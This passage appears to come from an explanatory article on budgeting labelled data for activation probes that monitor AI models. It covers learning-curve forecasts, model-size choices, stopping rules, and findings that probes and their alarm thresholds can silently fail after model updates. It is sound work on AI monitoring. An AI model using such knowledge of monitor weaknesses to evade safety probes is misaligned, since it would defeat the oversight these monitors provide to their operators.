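| Task | Missed target, power law, 1 round | Missed target, new method, 1 round | Extra cost, 1 round | Missed target, power law, 5 rounds | Missed target, new method, 5 rounds | Extra cost, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
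| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 19% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 99% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 49% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K | 77% | 12% | 203% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes, road mapping | 95% | 52% | 16% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| VOC | 36% | 25% | 56% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

The new method missed fewer targets on every task, and on most tasks it did much better with five rounds than with one. On CIFAR-10 it still missed 29% of targets after five rounds because it relied on the same power law.

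A newer method also measures how much the forecast depends on the target. In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which medical images to label. From a pilot using up to 30% of the budget, they estimated how many labels each would need to reach a target accuracy, then recalculated with the target up to five points higher or lower. For brain scans, with a target accuracy of 95%, random selection needed an estimated 1,800 labels, and moving the target changed that estimate by about 7,100. The method they recommended needed an estimated 895 labels, and moving the target changed that estimate by about 1,630. A team whose target is a guess should make the same check before committing its budget.

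A team can also choose to measure next at the dataset size where the forecast is least certain, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) does. This is more useful for translators, where each run takes a lot of compute, than for probes.

### More labels or a larger model

Wu and Wei tested whether their laws can predict when reading activations from a larger model takes fewer resources than adding labels. In the earlier example, a team with 10,000 labels wants to lower the truth error to 0.13. The laws predict that the team needs 14,900 labels with the 7B model and 7,230 with the 14B model. Wu and Wei measure resource use by multiplying the number of parameters, in billions, by the number of labels. This gives about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the 14B model should take fewer resources, which matches the measurements.

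The predicted costs differ by only 6%, far less than the usual error in the laws' label forecasts, so the right choice in this example is weak evidence for them. A larger test used 45 choices between the current model and the next size up:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Wu and Wei's two laws | 33 |
| Move to the larger model once the current curve has flattened | 26 |
| Joint formula for model size and labels, from language-model pretraining | 20 |
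| Add labels if the current model's own fitted curve reaches the target | 18 |
| Additive formula for model size and labels, from language-model pretraining | 17 |

Tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 of the 45 choices right on average. The rule based on the current model's own curve did worse, partly because it never compares the costs. Wu and Wei kept only cases where both options reached the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other, so the test leaves out options with similar costs and cases where one option can never reach the target. Several cases also involve the same pair of models with different numbers of labels, so the choices are not independent.

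Multiplying parameters by labels measures the computation needed to pass the training examples through the model once, which is usually a small part of the total cost. With 500 tokens per example, a GPU performing 200 trillion operations per second would take about nine minutes for either option, and the two times would differ by about half a minute.

Including the price of labels can greatly change the comparison. The team in the example can reuse its 10,000 existing labels with the 14B model because the labels describe the statements rather than the model. It would therefore need no new labels to move to the 14B model, but 4,900 more to stay with the 7B model.

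The cost of running the monitor can favour the smaller model instead. Most probes read the model already serving users, which the safety team does not choose. To probe a larger model, the team would also have to run that model on all the traffic. At a million exchanges a day, the daily traffic is about 140 times the size of the 7,230-text training set. Wu and Wei note that a team can apply other prices to the same forecasts, but they tested the 45 choices with only one.

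### When to stop buying the same kind of label

A simple rule is to stop collecting data when doubling the dataset again would improve performance by less than a fixed amount, such as Checkervarty's threshold of 0.01 in AUROC. In that study, the measured gain from one size to the next had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, even when averaged over eight draws, so noise could move the stopping point by a whole step. A team should therefore wait for two small gains in a row, though some curves rise again after a flat stretch.

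Other signals need fewer test labels. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected a model's suggested labels for medieval Latin texts over nine rounds. The share of suggestions the annotator changed levelled off after the fourth round, as did the test scores. This pattern comes from one project and was identified only in hindsight. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) tests a rule for when to stop labelling, using classifiers trained on few examples. In all nine cases where the rule's condition for stopping was met, doubling the labels would have added no more than one percentage point of accuracy. But the gain was also that small in about a quarter of the cases where the condition was not met.

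If performance levels off short of the target, the team needs to find out why before it spends more. Splitting the misses by kind of request is a good first step. With 1,600 labels, the hypothetical phishing probe missed 16% of plain requests and 63% of disguised ones. If training on one kind doesn't improve detection of the other, the team could reach its target with about 3,300 more disguised examples instead of 4,400 more in the original mix. The team could have done this analysis right after the pilot.

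The team can also train the same probe on part of a realistic test collection and score it on the rest. If that probe does well, as Checkervarty's instruction probes did, the problem is the original training data. If that data is synthetic, using a more detailed prompt to generate it may help more than adding examples.

If the probe does badly even on realistic data, the team should check a sample of the labels and try other layers and probe designs. If none of this helps, the team has to change the target. For example, it could let the probe flag 5% of harmless traffic instead of 1% and send everything flagged to a second monitor.

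A fitted error floor alone is weak evidence that a target is out of reach. Machnio and colleagues rejected one labelling method for skin images because they predicted from a pilot that its accuracy could never exceed 54.7%. With all the data labelled, its accuracy reached 68.7%.

### Forecasting again after a model update

A probe can stop working when developers change the model it reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and scored the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

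In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated model, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the updated model usually still contained the information the probes needed. Another repair needed no labels. It used ordinary texts to learn a map from the new activations to the old ones, then applied the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and that standard may be too low for a deployed monitor.

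A serious problem with the alarm threshold can also fail to show up in AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left them unchanged through updates to the model. In 10 of 18 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1% to 15%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine cases they report. Mapping the new activations to the old ones often left the rate well off target, so a team that uses this mapping still has to reset the threshold.

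After an update, a team should reset the threshold and measure the miss rate again before it buys more labels. If the probe falls short, the team can retrain it on the requests it has already labelled. Retraining at several training-set sizes also gives a new learning curve without new labels. The team needs a new forecast because the old constants may no longer apply. In Wu and Wei's experiment, instruction-tuned models needed far fewer labels than base models. The team needs a new pilot only if the old labels describe the model's own behaviour.

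### When a forecast isn't worth making

Some probes need so little data that the pilot already collects enough. When Checkervarty's prompts described the expected conversations, all four learning curves for high-stakes situations flattened at 110 to 170 examples, and three of the four for harmful replies flattened at 110 to 350. Generating several hundred examples takes less effort than measuring a curve and fitting formulas to it. Generating much larger datasets may also take less effort than forecasting when a language model supplies the labels, as it did for the cyber-misuse probe trained on more than a million labelled chunks.

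Even when data is cheap, a team should test on realistic cases each time it doubles the amount of data, and keep the best version. The instruction probe trained on Llama's conversations got worse after 80 examples, so a team that generated as many as it could afford would have ended up with a worse probe. For synthetic data, money is better spent on these test cases than on forecasting.

Forecasts are more useful when experts have to do the labelling, when each round takes months, or when the team must commit to a budget in advance. Even then, they may not change how much data the team buys. The phishing team doubled its data twice and stopped, and it would have done the same without fitting a formula. The team got a rough budget from the forecasts. It also got an early warning that it might not reach the target, but this turned out to be wrong.
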